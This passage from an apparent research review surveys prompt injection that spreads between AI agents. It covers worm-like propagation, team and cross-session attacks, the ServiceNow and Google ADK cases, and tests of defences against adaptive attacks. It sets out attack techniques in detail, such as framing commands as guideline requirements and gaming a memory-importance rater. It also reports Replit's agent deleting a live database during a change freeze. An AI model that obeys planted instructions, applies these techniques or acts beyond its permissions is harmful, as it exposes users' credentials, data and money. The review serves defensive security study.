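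Zhang and colleagues project that an attack would infect nearly all of 40,000 OpenClaw assistants within seven or eight rounds of contact, but there is reason for caution. The projection assumes that every infected assistant meets five others per round. At 0.84 infections per meeting, each would infect 4.2 others per round at first. In the file-sharing simulations, assistants infected early infected only 1.3 to 2.1 others in total.

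### What rewriting does to an instruction

Agents usually summarise or reword what they read, which can weaken an instruction. Zhang and colleagues found that after several rewrites, an order from a coordinator could turn into a suggestion from a peer, and the technical directions became vaguer. They think this is why the attack succeeded less often when each agent wrote out the text itself. Spreading the instruction through a link or a skill avoids the problem because every victim reads the same original. The written version also has a check against drift: the infected assistant asks its victim to paste back the altered file and compares it word for word with the intended text.

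Rewording can remove the instructions that spread an attack but leave the attacker's goal. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 98% of assistants kept the goal in memory, but only 71% also kept enough of the instructions to spread it. The 27% that kept the goal without enough of the instructions no longer infect others but may still act on the goal.

Malla and Siby (2026) report in *From Monoliths to Swarms* that restating an instruction can also make an attack more effective. They gave the same web tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents with separate roles, using the same models and tools. In one attack, a link in an email leads to a fake Amazon login page, and the agent enters the user's saved password. In the other, a shopping site shows an error at checkout, and a planted forum post recommends saving the user's session details to a file and uploading it to a site the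 attacker controls. In the team, a research agent finds the post and asks a file-handling agent to do the upload, which by then looks like an ordinary technical task.

The table gives the share of runs in which the attacker obtained the full password or session details. Each percentage is based on 36 runs, 12 in each of three configurations.

| Model | Fake login, one agent | Fake login, team | Forum post, one agent | Forum post, team |
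|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 100% | 6% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 92% | 75% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 69% | 58% | 67% |

Two models mostly resisted an attack when each ran as a single agent, but failed much more often when each ran as a team of agents. In the standard configuration of the fake-login test, GPT-5.4 never gave away the password in 12 single-agent runs, but gave it away in 92% of team runs.

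Malla and Siby think each restatement dropped the details that might have aroused suspicion. That is plausible, but they did not test it separately. Each agent on the team also saw less of the task and may have trusted a request because it came from another agent on the team. Giving the file-handling agent the original forum post along with the request would help separate these explanations.

GPT-5.2 did better as a team against the forum post, but not because it recognised the attack. When an attack on a GPT team failed, it was usually because an agent wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool it needed. In some other runs, an agent summarised the post without reading its body, so the malicious instructions never reached the team. A bad summary can stop an attack by accident, but it would also lose legitimate information.

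A third attack worked only on teams of agents. Two malicious websites got two agents to delegate to each other until the software crashed. This happened in 83% of runs with GPT-5.2 and in none with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Surviving into the next session

An instruction can outlast a session if the agent saves it somewhere that a later session will read. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* tested this with 486 cases in shopping, travel and finance. In the first session, an attacker sent a request meant to make the agent save false or harmful information. The researchers then deleted the conversation, kept the saved data, and started a new session with an innocent request. They ran each case three times on each of five models.

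| Stage | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| The agent saves the information | 77.4% |
| Once saved, the information enters the new session's context | 86.3% |
| Once in context, it changes what the agent does | 64.6% |
| All three stages | 41.9% |

This attack is also a chain that fails if any stage fails, but its stages are spread over time. The chain broke at different stages in different models. In the shopping tests, GLM-5.1 saved the information in only 37% of cases, but usually acted on it when it returned to the context. Llama 3.1 8B saved it in 96% of cases but acted on it in only 40% of the cases where it came back. Llama is an old, small model, and excluding it would raise the overall average to about 48%. The most vulnerable model was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the newest.

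Information in a file that the software always loads entered the new context every time, while information in a memory that the agent has to search entered about half the time. Most of the failures happened because the agent never searched. By analogy, an A2A agent that reloads a whole conversation whenever it receives the contextId would also bring back old text every time, although the experiment did not test A2A conversations.

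Lee and Tiwari had already found that an attacker could influence a memory search. In their simulated town, GPT-4o agents talked in pairs and recalled only three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a model had rated each one. The planted text scored about 2 out of 10, and the infection soon died out. When they added a line telling the rating model to give the highest score, the text scored 10 and infected all 20 agents in a town within about six turns.

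An instruction saved in a startup file can survive repeated restarts. Zhang and colleagues restarted infected assistants five times in each of 90 trials. The malicious text was still in the file at the end of every trial, and the assistants carried out its commands again after an average of 78–90% of restarts, depending on how the text had arrived.

Ordinary work files can carry an attack too. Liao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition*, ran 270 two-session cases on seven models. In one case, the agent summarises customer support records in the first session and adds a request to send an extra copy elsewhere. In the second session, it submits the summary as the user asked and also sends the copy to the attacker. The full attack succeeded in 50.2% of the 1,890 runs, even though the agent started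 the second session with no memory of the first conversation. The rate ranged from 35.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 61.1% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

Liao and colleagues measured these rates for a powerful attacker who controls the skills used in both sessions. The first skill puts the malicious content in the file, and the second tells the agent to use it. They therefore did not measure how often an agent with a benign second skill would act on the same file.

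In both experiments, false information persisted more often than instructions did. In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, attacks that planted a false fact succeeded in 73.6% of cases, compared with 35.5% for those that tried to change the agent's actions and 6.8% for those that tried to change its preferences. Liao and colleagues likewise found that false evidence succeeded in 61.0% of runs and saved instructions in 49.5%. In one of their examples, a false record lists an unresolved software fault as fixed, and a later session repeats the error in advice to customers. The record contains no suspicious command for the second agent to refuse, so the attack succeeds if that agent trusts its own records.

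Clearing an agent's memory may not end an attack, because the agent can read an infected file again. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, an infection could stall for more than 20 time steps and then resume when someone's assistant opened an old document. If the financial assistant had saved a malicious instruction, its owner would have to check its notes, any reports it had sent to others, and the conversation stored by the research assistant, which the owner cannot directly inspect or erase.

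## Has it happened in deployed systems?

Security researchers have shown in real software that an outsider's text can make one agent give tasks to a more powerful one. No public report up to early October 2026 appears to document a criminal doing this. When Unit 42 published its demonstrations of session smuggling, it said it had not seen the technique used in real attacks, and the main cases since then also come from researchers.

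Harm by an agent does not by itself show that someone attacked it. Agents can draw each other into harmful behaviour without an attacker. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on agents that had exchanged messages during a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody outside had injected an instruction, so this was not prompt injection. A single agent can also do damage without being attacked. *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (Help Net Security, 2026) recounts how Replit's coding agent deleted a live database of more than 1,200 executive records during a freeze on changes.

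### ServiceNow's agents

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage support tickets and other internal work. Its Now Assist agents can find and call each other when one of them can't finish a job alone. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at the security company AppOmni, turned this feature against an administrator in a test that The Hacker News (2025) reported that November:

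1. Costello created a user who could open tickets but couldn't read other people's.
2. As that user, he opened a ticket with instructions in its description. They told any agent that read it to copy in the text of a restricted ticket, and to look for another agent if it couldn't do so itself.
3. An administrator asked an agent that categorises tickets to process the new one.
4. That agent recruited a second agent, which could read and change records. The second agent copied the restricted text into the attacker's ticket.

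The second agent could open the restricted ticket because Now Assist agents normally run with the rights of whoever started the job, in this case the administrator. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email data out of the system.

Three default settings made the recruitment possible. Both available language models supported it, agents published to the same channel automatically joined the same team, and each new agent was visible to its teammates. The attack also needed tools that ran without human approval. AppOmni does not report how many customers use that combination.

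ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. Costello also blamed the configuration rather than the AI. Each customer therefore has to find the relevant settings, although AppOmni says that administrators often don't realise their agents are on the same team.

Costello deployed the agents for his own test, so the case shows a weakness in a commercial product but not an attack on one of its customers. AppOmni also had a commercial interest in the finding, since on 19 November 2025 it announced a product that monitors ServiceNow agents for such attacks (AppOmni, 2025).

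### Google's ADK repository

Google develops the Python version of its Agent Development Kit (ADK) in a public repository on GitHub, where anyone can report a problem in an *issue* or propose new code in a *pull request*. Google used AI agents to help its maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept. Lisichkin, a researcher at Pillar Security, found that an outsider could use one of these agents to start another that had greater powers.

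The weaker agent sorted incoming pull requests and could read them, label them and post comments. The stronger agents acted only on commands from trusted people, given in comments that began with a set phrase. But the sorting agent posted its comments from an account called adk-bot, which had trusted collaborator status. If text in a pull request could make the agent write a comment beginning with the set phrase, the software would accept it as a collaborator's command and pass it to a stronger agent.

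Lisichkin tested this in a simulated copy of the repository. The sorting agent ignored his first attempts because its instructions told it to apply the project's contribution guidelines. It complied once he presented the command as something those guidelines required. Another researcher had already made Google's real sorting agent repeat a harmless marker in the live repository, which is evidence that outsiders could influence it. Lisichkin demonstrated the step from the sorting agent to the second agent only in the copy.

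The attacker could then steal a token that allowed changes to comments and reviews. With it, they could make it look as if a maintainer had requested an automated review of a malicious pull request and the reviewer had approved the code. A person would still have to merge the code.

Soon after this discovery, Google added two more agents with a similar weakness. One analysed new issues, and the other wrote code to fix an issue when a collaborator posted a command. The first agent again used the adk-bot account, which counted as a collaborator, so it could post that command. Its comment only had to start the second agent, which would then read the attacker's instructions in the issue.

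The second agent could run only two command-line programs, but one of them, Git, can launch others. The agent could also write files without restriction. Together these gaps let an attacker run any code on the machine and take the bot's access token, a Google API key and a key to a Google Cloud account.

It is unclear what an attacker could have done with the token and the cloud account. Lisichkin could not determine whether the token allowed changes to the main version of the code. Google told him that the cloud account had access to Vertex AI, its platform for AI models, in a project used only for managing GitHub. The Hacker News' *Google Deletes 3 ADK AI Workflows After Malicious GitHub Issue Could Trigger* (2026) notes that Pillar's demonstrations are not evidence of a real attack or a compromised ADK release. The Hacker News asked Pillar where it had run the demonstrations but had received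 no answer by publication. The flaw was in the repository's automation, so it did not affect agents that other developers had built with ADK.

Google deleted three workflows, the automated jobs that ran these agents, in a patch dated 9 June. It gave Lisichkin an honourable mention for his first report but no bounty. Its panel reasoned that a maintainer would still have to merge the malicious code, and said it does not reward attacks that need social engineering.

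That reasoning fits the second report less well, because an attacker could take the credentials without anyone merging anything. Google argued that the impact was limited, since code passes through another internal review before it reaches Google's codebase. Google had not decided on a reward when Lisichkin published on 3 August. RBC-Ukraine, relaying an article in The Register, mentions only the refusal, which makes it look like Google's verdict on both reports.

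Google was certainly running the vulnerable agents, since The Hacker News found a pull request that the bot generated on 4 June. Pillar claims this was the first such case in production, but that depends on whether Costello's earlier test counts, which used a commercial product but not a customer's live system.

The ADK case also differs from Unit 42's demonstrations, where the financial assistant had to act on another agent's messages for the attack to work. In the ADK repository, ordinary software checked which account had posted a comment and started the stronger agent, so a model better at recognising suspicious messages from other agents would not have fixed that check.

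### Protocol pivoting

Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, coined the term *protocol pivoting* in a preprint of May 2026, *Protocol Pivoting* (2026). It means entering a system through one protocol and exploiting the trust between protocols to reach something available only through another. In June he described the sequence in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, a body that sets internet standards. The draft, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), has four steps:

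1. An agent that uses MCP reads content containing a planted instruction.
2. The agent calls an MCP tool to reach a service inside the organisation's network.
3. It delegates a task over A2A to a second agent, which gives the request the trust it would give the first agent.
4. The second agent negotiates with an outside service under the first agent's identity.

The third step is cross-agent prompt injection if the planted instruction is passed along with the task. The flaws reported in the news in October belong to the second step.

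Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, lists five organisations that had repaired their MCP servers after reports from Mohiuddin: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate DINUM, and the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia. All five servers had a form of *server-side request forgery*, in which an MCP server fetches a web address supplied by an agent without checking where it leads. Whoever controls the address can then make the server contact internal systems that outsiders can't reach.

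Google's flaw was in its MCP Toolbox for Databases and had a severity of 8 out of 10. The software followed redirects without checking their destination, so a crafted request could send it to an internal address. Google added lists of allowed and blocked address ranges. JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching documentation, and only one of them checked addresses against an approved list. Mohiuddin rates that flaw as medium severity and says the bank has fixed it.

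The French article *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA* also reports that in September the security company Rapid7 fixed a flaw rated 2.7. Infobae gives the same two ratings. The French article also says the US federal government acknowledged vulnerabilities. According to Stanciuc, Mohiuddin still had unresolved findings in October on five federal servers, including one that handles veterans' claims.

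The technical details of the Google and JPMorgan flaws do not support the French article's claim that in every case an attacker could get one agent to pass malicious instructions to others. Exploiting either flaw requires only one manipulated agent, or anyone else who can choose the address, and Google's repair would work the same way without a second agent. Syed's draft treats request forgery and protocol pivoting separately, and describes protocol pivoting as an area for further analysis. It reports tests of his scanning tool on purpose-built examples and leaves production systems to future work.

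Mohiuddin argued in May that the problem is structural, and he sees the repeated mistake as confirmation because the teams that made it shared no code or owner. The repetition is fair evidence that developers of MCP servers tend to forget the same check, but much weaker evidence about whether agents trust each other too readily.

Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec, who has also studied attacks on MCP, objects that protocol pivoting is essentially a form of prompt injection (*ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*). He seems right about how the attack begins, since the first step is a planted instruction. The new term could still be useful if it leads developers to examine the handover from MCP to A2A, where one protocol's checks may stop before the other's begin. For the flaws with published details, though, the older term "request forgery" is more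 informative because it identifies what the developers had to fix.

*Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent in Google's* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a different flaw in Google's AI platform, through which one compromised agent could take over every other agent in a project using a single edit permission. The damage spreads from agent to agent through access rights, so no agent has to act on a malicious message.

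### Have criminals used it?

Attackers do target single agents. Help Net Security describes a malicious pull request that hijacked Amazon Q, a coding assistant, with instructions to wipe the user's files and cloud resources.

Planted text is also becoming more common. Prasad reports in *The web is now weaponized against your AI agents* that a Google team scanning 2–3 billion web pages a month found 32% more malicious injection attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites the security company Check Point, whose detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to almost 1% of the prompts it observed. These figures count attempts, so they don't show how many agents obeyed or whether any passed the instruction on.

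The closest thing to evidence of hostile interest in agent-to-agent attacks comes from the ADK repository. Lisichkin gave Google a log of other people's injection attempts there. At least one of those people was a researcher. Lisichkin does not identify the others or report that any of the attempts reached the stronger agents.

The lack of a confirmed criminal case is only mildly reassuring. A victim who received the expected answer might never look at the messages between the agents, and a company that discovered its credentials had been stolen might not trace the theft to a comment by its own bot. But criminals may have had little reason to involve a second agent while simpler attacks on one agent still work.

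### How common are vulnerable systems?

The ServiceNow and ADK cases show that real developers connect agents in ways an outsider can exploit. They can't be used to estimate how common this is, because Costello and Lisichkin went looking for weaknesses and published what they found. Systems that resisted similar attempts would rarely be reported.

Incident databases don't solve this problem. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents has an AI-generated entry on the ADK case, *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026), which describes the flaws as a breach of obligations to protect intellectual property. Anyone counting such entries could mistake a researcher's proof of concept for an attack with victims.

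A survey of many systems would be more useful. BlueRock Security scanned more than 7,000 MCP servers for request forgery and found an exposure in 36.7% of them. According to CloudTweaks (2026), that figure covers one pattern in one collection of servers and is not a rate for the whole industry. No comparable survey of agent-to-agent weaknesses seems to exist, and one would be harder to carry out because, while a scanner can send a test address to a server from outside, the link between two agents may be visible only to the company that runs them.

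## Can an agent recognise a malicious peer or a hidden instruction?

A client agent can check a remote agent's identity before connecting and examine each message that arrives afterwards. An identity check helps against impostors, but Unit 42's research assistant was not impersonating anyone. Examining its messages might have exposed it. However, researchers have mostly tested such methods on planted text, and attackers who adapt to a particular method usually get past it.

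### What a signed Agent Card proves

An Agent Card contains the address to which a client sends its work, so an attacker who can substitute a false card can redirect that work. Ghumare describes a form of impersonation in which the false card copies a trusted one and changes only the address. Version 1.0 of A2A specifies how to sign a card and check the signature:

1. The publisher rewrites the card in a standard form, with fixed rules for field order and spacing, so that the same content always produces the same bytes.
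2. The publisher signs those bytes with a private key and adds the signature to the card.
3. The client fetches the card and puts its content into the same standard form.
4. The client looks up the matching public key, using a key name and a web address supplied with the signature.
5. The client checks the signature with that key. The check fails if anyone has changed the card since the publisher signed it.

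A successful check shows that the holder of a certain key signed the card. An attacker can pass the check by creating a key, signing a false card with it and supplying the address of the matching public key. The client therefore needs a way to confirm which keys belong to the company it wants to deal with. Ghumare also treats the decision to trust an organisation as separate from checking its signature. A2A has no standard registry of agents to help with that decision.

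Signing an agent's card is optional in A2A, although Lotfi and colleagues describe it as the protocol's only way to verify an agent's identity at discovery. A rogue agent with a signed card could still advertise tax advice, receive a customer's confidential records and return invented figures without breaking any A2A rule, because nobody has to verify the skills it lists.

A trusted agent that an attacker has taken over also passes the check, because its card and key are still genuine. A client could keep a copy of the card and look for changes, but the attacker can replace the agent's instructions without changing the card. Unit 42 recommends signed cards while acknowledging that they don't stop a trusted agent from being subverted. It also says that signed cards create a tamper-evident record of all interactions, but a card's signature doesn't cover the messages that follow.

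### Context grounding

Unit 42 proposes *context grounding* to catch a malicious agent that has passed the identity check. The client agent records the purpose of the user's original request as a "task anchor" and compares each message from the remote agent with it. If a message departs too far from that purpose, the client flags a possible hijacking and ends the session.

Unit 42 does not specify how to measure the departure. One option is an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The client could then calculate a similarity score and stop if it falls below a chosen threshold.

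Suppose the anchor is "brief the customer on AI market news" and the threshold is 0.50. The scores in this example are invented:

| What the research assistant sends | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| asks which industries to cover | 0.85 | passes |
| asks which companies in those industries the customer owns | 0.74 | passes |
| asks how large each holding is, to put the most relevant news first | 0.66 | passes |
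| asks what the customer has discussed already, to avoid repetition | 0.58 | passes |
| asks which tools the assistant has, to choose a format for the briefing | 0.53 | passes |
| tells the assistant to buy 10 shares | 0.20 | session ends |

The check stops the share purchase but allows every question, so the research assistant obtains the portfolio, the conversation history and the list of tools. With a threshold of 0.60, the client would stop the last two questions, but only after it had revealed the customer's holdings. A threshold of 0.80 would protect the holdings, but it would also end the session if an honest research assistant's question about whether to give prices in dollars or euros scored 0.70.

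Comparing every message with the original request, rather than with the previous message, has the advantage that the standard can't drift with the conversation. The client could also score the whole exchange, or check whether the briefing needs the information requested. Either might catch the gradual questions, though the client would need a good idea of what a briefing normally requires.

Even the share purchase could pass if the attacker presented it as part of the job. Mentioning the briefing might raise the message's similarity score, although the purchase has nothing to do with the briefing.

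### Tests of similar checks

Unit 42 published no measurements of context grounding, but researchers have tested related checks on single agents. MELON runs an agent twice, replacing the user's request the second time with a harmless instruction to summarise the tool results. If both runs produce the same tool call, MELON flags it as coming from the tool results. For example, it would flag a financial assistant's share purchase if the assistant made the same purchase when asked only to summarise a news reply.

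In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested MELON with an *adaptive attack*, which the attacker revises in response to the defence. A language model wrote candidate injections, the researchers ran them against the defended agent, and another model scored the results from 1 to 10. The first model then revised the more promising candidates, with up to 800 queries for each scenario. A fixed attack never succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON, but the adaptive search succeeded in 89% of scenarios. When the attacking model had information about how MELON worked, it soon wrote injections that applied only when the agent was doing the user's real task, so MELON's second run showed no sign of the attack.

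Gemini completed 58% of ordinary tasks with MELON and 74% without it. In separate tests on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, MELON made each run take roughly two to three and a half times as long.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to make a check closer to context grounding. Before acting, the agent writes out whether the latest tool result contains an instruction, and whether each tool call it plans serves a goal that the user authorised. The agent may use information from a tool result to pursue that goal, but may not adopt a new goal from it. This check examines the agent's planned action, whereas Unit 42 would examine the incoming message.

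The researchers added the parts of their method to Qwen3-4B one at a time. They tested each version with a fixed attack that imitates the labels in a conversation template:

| Version of the agent | Attack success | User's task completed under attack | User's task completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.2% | 31.9% | 61.9% |
| Trained on attacks | 3.6% | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| With the written checks as well | 2.4% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
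| With feedback on individual tokens as well | 1.4% | 58.1% | 65.0% |

Training on attacks accounts for most of the improvement in security. The written checks reduced successful attacks only from about 15 to 10 out of 420, but they helped the agent finish the user's task despite the attack. An agent that can separate an injected instruction from the useful text around it doesn't have to abandon the task.

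These agents read planted text and did not talk with a malicious partner, so the results provide little evidence about the gradual questions. Each answer might pass the written check, because sending it to the research assistant seems to serve the customer's goal.

### Filters and markers under attack

A filter is a separate model that reads incoming text and removes anything it classifies as an injection. Developers can add one without retraining the agent. They can also mark untrusted text to help the agent's own model recognise it. *Spotlighting* uses delimiters to distinguish text from different sources, and *prompt sandwiching* repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.

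Nasr and colleagues tested both markers and four filters on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and Slack tasks. These are their results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model behind Unit 42's financial assistant:

| Defence | Type | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | marker | 28% | 99% | 75% |
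| Prompt sandwiching | marker | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI | filter | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard | filter | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | filter | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | filter | 28% | 90% | 59% |

The markers had very little downside but gave almost no protection against the adaptive search. PIGuard was the most resistant, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. PromptGuard barely affected ordinary work, partly because it let most attacks through.

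A low success rate for a fixed attack can mislead developers into thinking a model needs no protection. The fixed attack failed every time against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence and in 47–81% with one of these six defences.

Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections contained nothing obviously malicious. Some presented the attacker's action as company policy, or as a step the agent had to complete before doing the user's task. Repeating the user's request doesn't help much when the agent treats the malicious action as part of that request. This is also a reason to doubt that context grounding would reliably stop a share purchase.

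Their attacker had more information than a malicious remote agent normally would. The search received the target agent's outputs and, for the filters, the detector's confidence score, whereas a remote agent sees only what the client sends it. But where the search succeeded against Gemini with one of these six defences, it needed a median of only 14 to 46 queries, depending on the defence. An attacker could also practise on its own copy of a publicly available filter before approaching a victim.

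Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, two of them mainly against jailbreaks, and adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. In a related competition with more than 500 participants, people defeated every challenge they faced. The study left out designs that fix an agent's plan before it reads untrusted text, because its attack could not have succeeded against them in most of the scenarios. The results therefore don't show that every possible defence fails.

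It is less clear how much filtering reduces an agent's usefulness. Nasr et al. found that PIGuard cut the share of tasks Gemini completed from 74% to 39%, but He et al. found no loss on the same benchmark with Qwen3-4B, which completed 64% with PIGuard and 62% without it. The two teams used different agents and may have configured the filter differently. A company would need to measure false alarms on its own traffic before relying on either result.

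Correctly detecting an injection can also stop useful work. In He and colleagues' tests, PromptGuard reduced the success of the template attack on Qwen3-4B from 46.2% to 0.2%. But the agent completed the user's task in only 16.2% of cases, about half as often as with no defence, because PromptGuard discarded the whole message that contained the injection. If an honest research assistant quoted a poisoned article in a briefing, the customer would lose the entire briefing.

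Messages between agents are harder to filter than documents because legitimate messages also contain requests. A filter strict enough to remove every request would stop the research assistant from asking about industries, while a more permissive one would probably allow at least some of the gradual questions.

In *A2AS*, Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025) propose a framework that combines markers with several other controls. Despite its name, A2AS is separate from the A2A protocol and applies to any software built around a language model. It wraps each input in tags that show its source and adds a cryptographic hash so that software can detect later changes. It also adds text telling the model to treat external content as untrusted and, by default, not to follow instructions from tools or other agents. Certificates enforced by software limit what an agent may do.

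Neelou and colleagues claim that the defensive passage in A2AS significantly reduces successful attacks, but they give no rate and leave benchmarking to later work. The A2AS tags resemble spotlighting, which failed against Nasr and colleagues' search. A matching hash shows only that nobody has altered the text, so a malicious instruction written by the research assistant would still pass the check.

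### Training a model to rank its sources

Developers can also train the model to follow the ranking of system message, user message and tool result, an approach called an *instruction hierarchy*. In one method, the developer inserts a malicious instruction into a tool result and trains the model to act as if the instruction were absent. In another, the developer trains the model to prefer a good response over a hijacked one.

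A2A complicates the ranking because its "user" role also covers messages that a client agent wrote. If a remote agent's software copied that role into its model's labels, it would give a stranger's agent the authority of a user. Replies to the client agent rank lower, as tool results, but the financial assistant can't ignore every request in them.

OpenAI trained an instruction hierarchy into its open model GPT-OSS-20B. He and colleagues attacked this model with an adaptive search based on Nasr and colleagues' method, and 92.5% of the attacks succeeded. Ye and colleagues had found that the same model identified the source of a passage mainly by its style, which may help explain the result. But He and colleagues did not compare the model with a version without the hierarchy, so the hierarchy may have prevented some weaker attacks.

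The study focused mainly on *adversarial training*, in which developers collect attacks that work and train the agent to resist them. It found that a larger collection did not necessarily produce a safer agent. An automated attacker called PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of practice tasks on Qwen3-4B, compared with 33.39% for another called RL-Hammer. After reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, however, the agent failed in 19 of 40 test cases against the most effective new attack, compared with 11 for the agent trained on RL-Hammer's attacks. PISmith's collection also gave the worse result in two of the other three comparisons.

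He and colleagues think that both attackers mostly reworded a few successful strategies. Their own system, PIPETTE, groups successful attacks by strategy and rewards the attacking model for finding new ones:

reward for novelty = success × (1 − share explained by known strategies)

Success is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails. A successful attack earns 0.1 if known strategies explain it almost completely (an explanation score of 0.9) and 0.8 if they explain it poorly (a score of 0.2). A language model assigns the explanation scores, and the researchers have not checked them against human judgement.

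Training can also make an agent too cautious. A simple reward gives the agent 1 if it completes the user's task and ignores the attack, and 0 otherwise, so an agent that resists the attack but gives up on the task gets the same score as one that obeys the attacker. Training Llama 3.1 8B to copy recorded good behaviour reduced the share of ordinary tasks it completed from 40% to about 16%. PIPETTE's feedback on individual tokens avoided this loss.

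The table shows the results of the adaptive search on 40 test cases, together with the share of 97 ordinary tasks that each agent completed. Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD are earlier training methods.

| Model | Training against injection | Success of the adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none added | 17.5% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta-SecAlign | 12.5% | 29.9% |
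| Llama 3.1 8B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | none added | 70.0% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 30.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | built-in hierarchy only | 92.5% | 50.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | built-in hierarchy and PIPETTE | 10.0% | 49.5% |

These results are promising, and the test cases were not easy. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the researchers chose 40 cases in which simple attacks had already worked on an unprotected Qwen3-4B.

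However, the attacker was fairly weak. A model with 4 billion parameters wrote the injections, with up to 248 attempts per case. Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro and allowed up to 800 queries. Their search succeeded in 96% of scenarios against a 70-billion-parameter model trained with Meta-SecAlign, while the search by He and colleagues succeeded in 12.5% of cases against the 8-billion-parameter version. The different target models may explain part of this gap, but PIPETTE needs a test against an attacker as capable as Gemini 2.5 Pro before anyone can call it robust.

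Training can still increase the number of queries an attack needs. The median before a successful attack was 14 against Llama 3.3 70B and 37 against the version with Meta-SecAlign. The increase might deter an attacker who has to start a new session for every attempt, or give the client's owner time to notice the failures. It would matter less to a malicious agent that serves thousands of clients.

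### A test on a team of agents

Paul and Nandy tested defences on a system of six agents, including an orchestrator, a compliance agent and an agent that wrote code. They tried 14 attack routes: three through user input, four through tool results, four through messages between agents and three through manipulation of the orchestrator. Before they added the defences, 31.2% of injections succeeded. Instructions in the agents' system messages offered limited protection, since four of the six agents could still be made to exceed their role in at least one way.

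Four defences together reduced the overall success rate to 4.2%:

| Defence | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| signed messages with a record of where their content came from | 91% fewer successful injections between agents |
| cleaning of text wherever it enters or leaves an agent | 78% fewer successful injections through tool results |
| only the tools each role needs | no remaining cases of an agent gaining extra privileges |
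| detection of unusual message patterns | 84% of attacks that spread through the orchestrator caught |

The record of origins probably matters more than the signature. An honest compliance agent would validly sign a message containing planted text, but the record could show that the text came from a web page. The receiving agent could then refuse to treat that text as an approval.

Neither the abstract nor Paul and Nandy's slides give a false-alarm rate or the number of legitimate tasks lost, although the slides say that every known approach sacrifices some trustworthiness, usefulness or speed. The slides also say, without giving a source, that adaptive attackers succeed against single defences more than 85% of the time, but they give no such figure for the four defences combined. The reduction to 4.2% may therefore not hold against an attacker who studies the system.

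The results also depend on who controls the agents. Paul and Nandy's attacker owns none of the six agents, so the operator can make all of them sign messages and record their sources honestly. But if the research assistant were itself malicious, it could sign every message correctly and present its own instruction as the result of legitimate research, and the financial assistant would have no independent record to check this against.

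## What limits the damage once an instruction gets through?

Suppose the research assistant's messages pass every filter and the financial assistant's model follows the malicious instructions in them. Before the customer loses anything, software still has to run the model's call to buy_stock or send its answer to the research assistant. A control at either point can work even if the attacker has completely deceived the model, but a control on purchases won't stop a harmful answer from being sent.

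### Approval outside the conversation

Unit 42 considers human approval of sensitive actions the most effective defence, provided the approval is *out-of-band*, meaning it uses a channel the model cannot influence. When the model tries to call buy_stock, the software around it pauses and prompts the customer for approval, either in a fixed part of the app or through a push notification. The purchase goes ahead only if the customer agrees.

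If the model asked for the customer's approval in the chat, a deceived model could describe the purchase as a routine step in preparing the briefing, or report an approval that the customer never gave. Fixed software can avoid both problems by copying the company and the number of shares from the tool call and receiving the customer's answer directly. Approval lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because an attacker may still try to subvert the approval step.

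A2A's AUTH_REQUIRED state lets an agent pause and request permission, but that same agent supplies the explanation for the request. AGNTCY's identity service has a separate approval step that sends a registered device a notification naming the calling agent, the agent or server it is calling, and the tool. A customer who had asked for news and saw buy_stock in the notification would have a good reason to refuse. AGNTCY wants to link the two mechanisms so that the person also sees the job they delegated, but nobody has built that link yet.

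Every approval request interrupts someone, and Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) warns that users may confirm a warning without reading it. It adds that approval can be disruptive or ineffective for jobs that run in the background. Software that tracks where data came from can let some actions through without asking. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), such tracking reduced human interventions on AgentDojo by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6, and agents completed the same share of tasks. The comparison counts prompts, so it doesn't show whether people would read the remaining ones more carefully.

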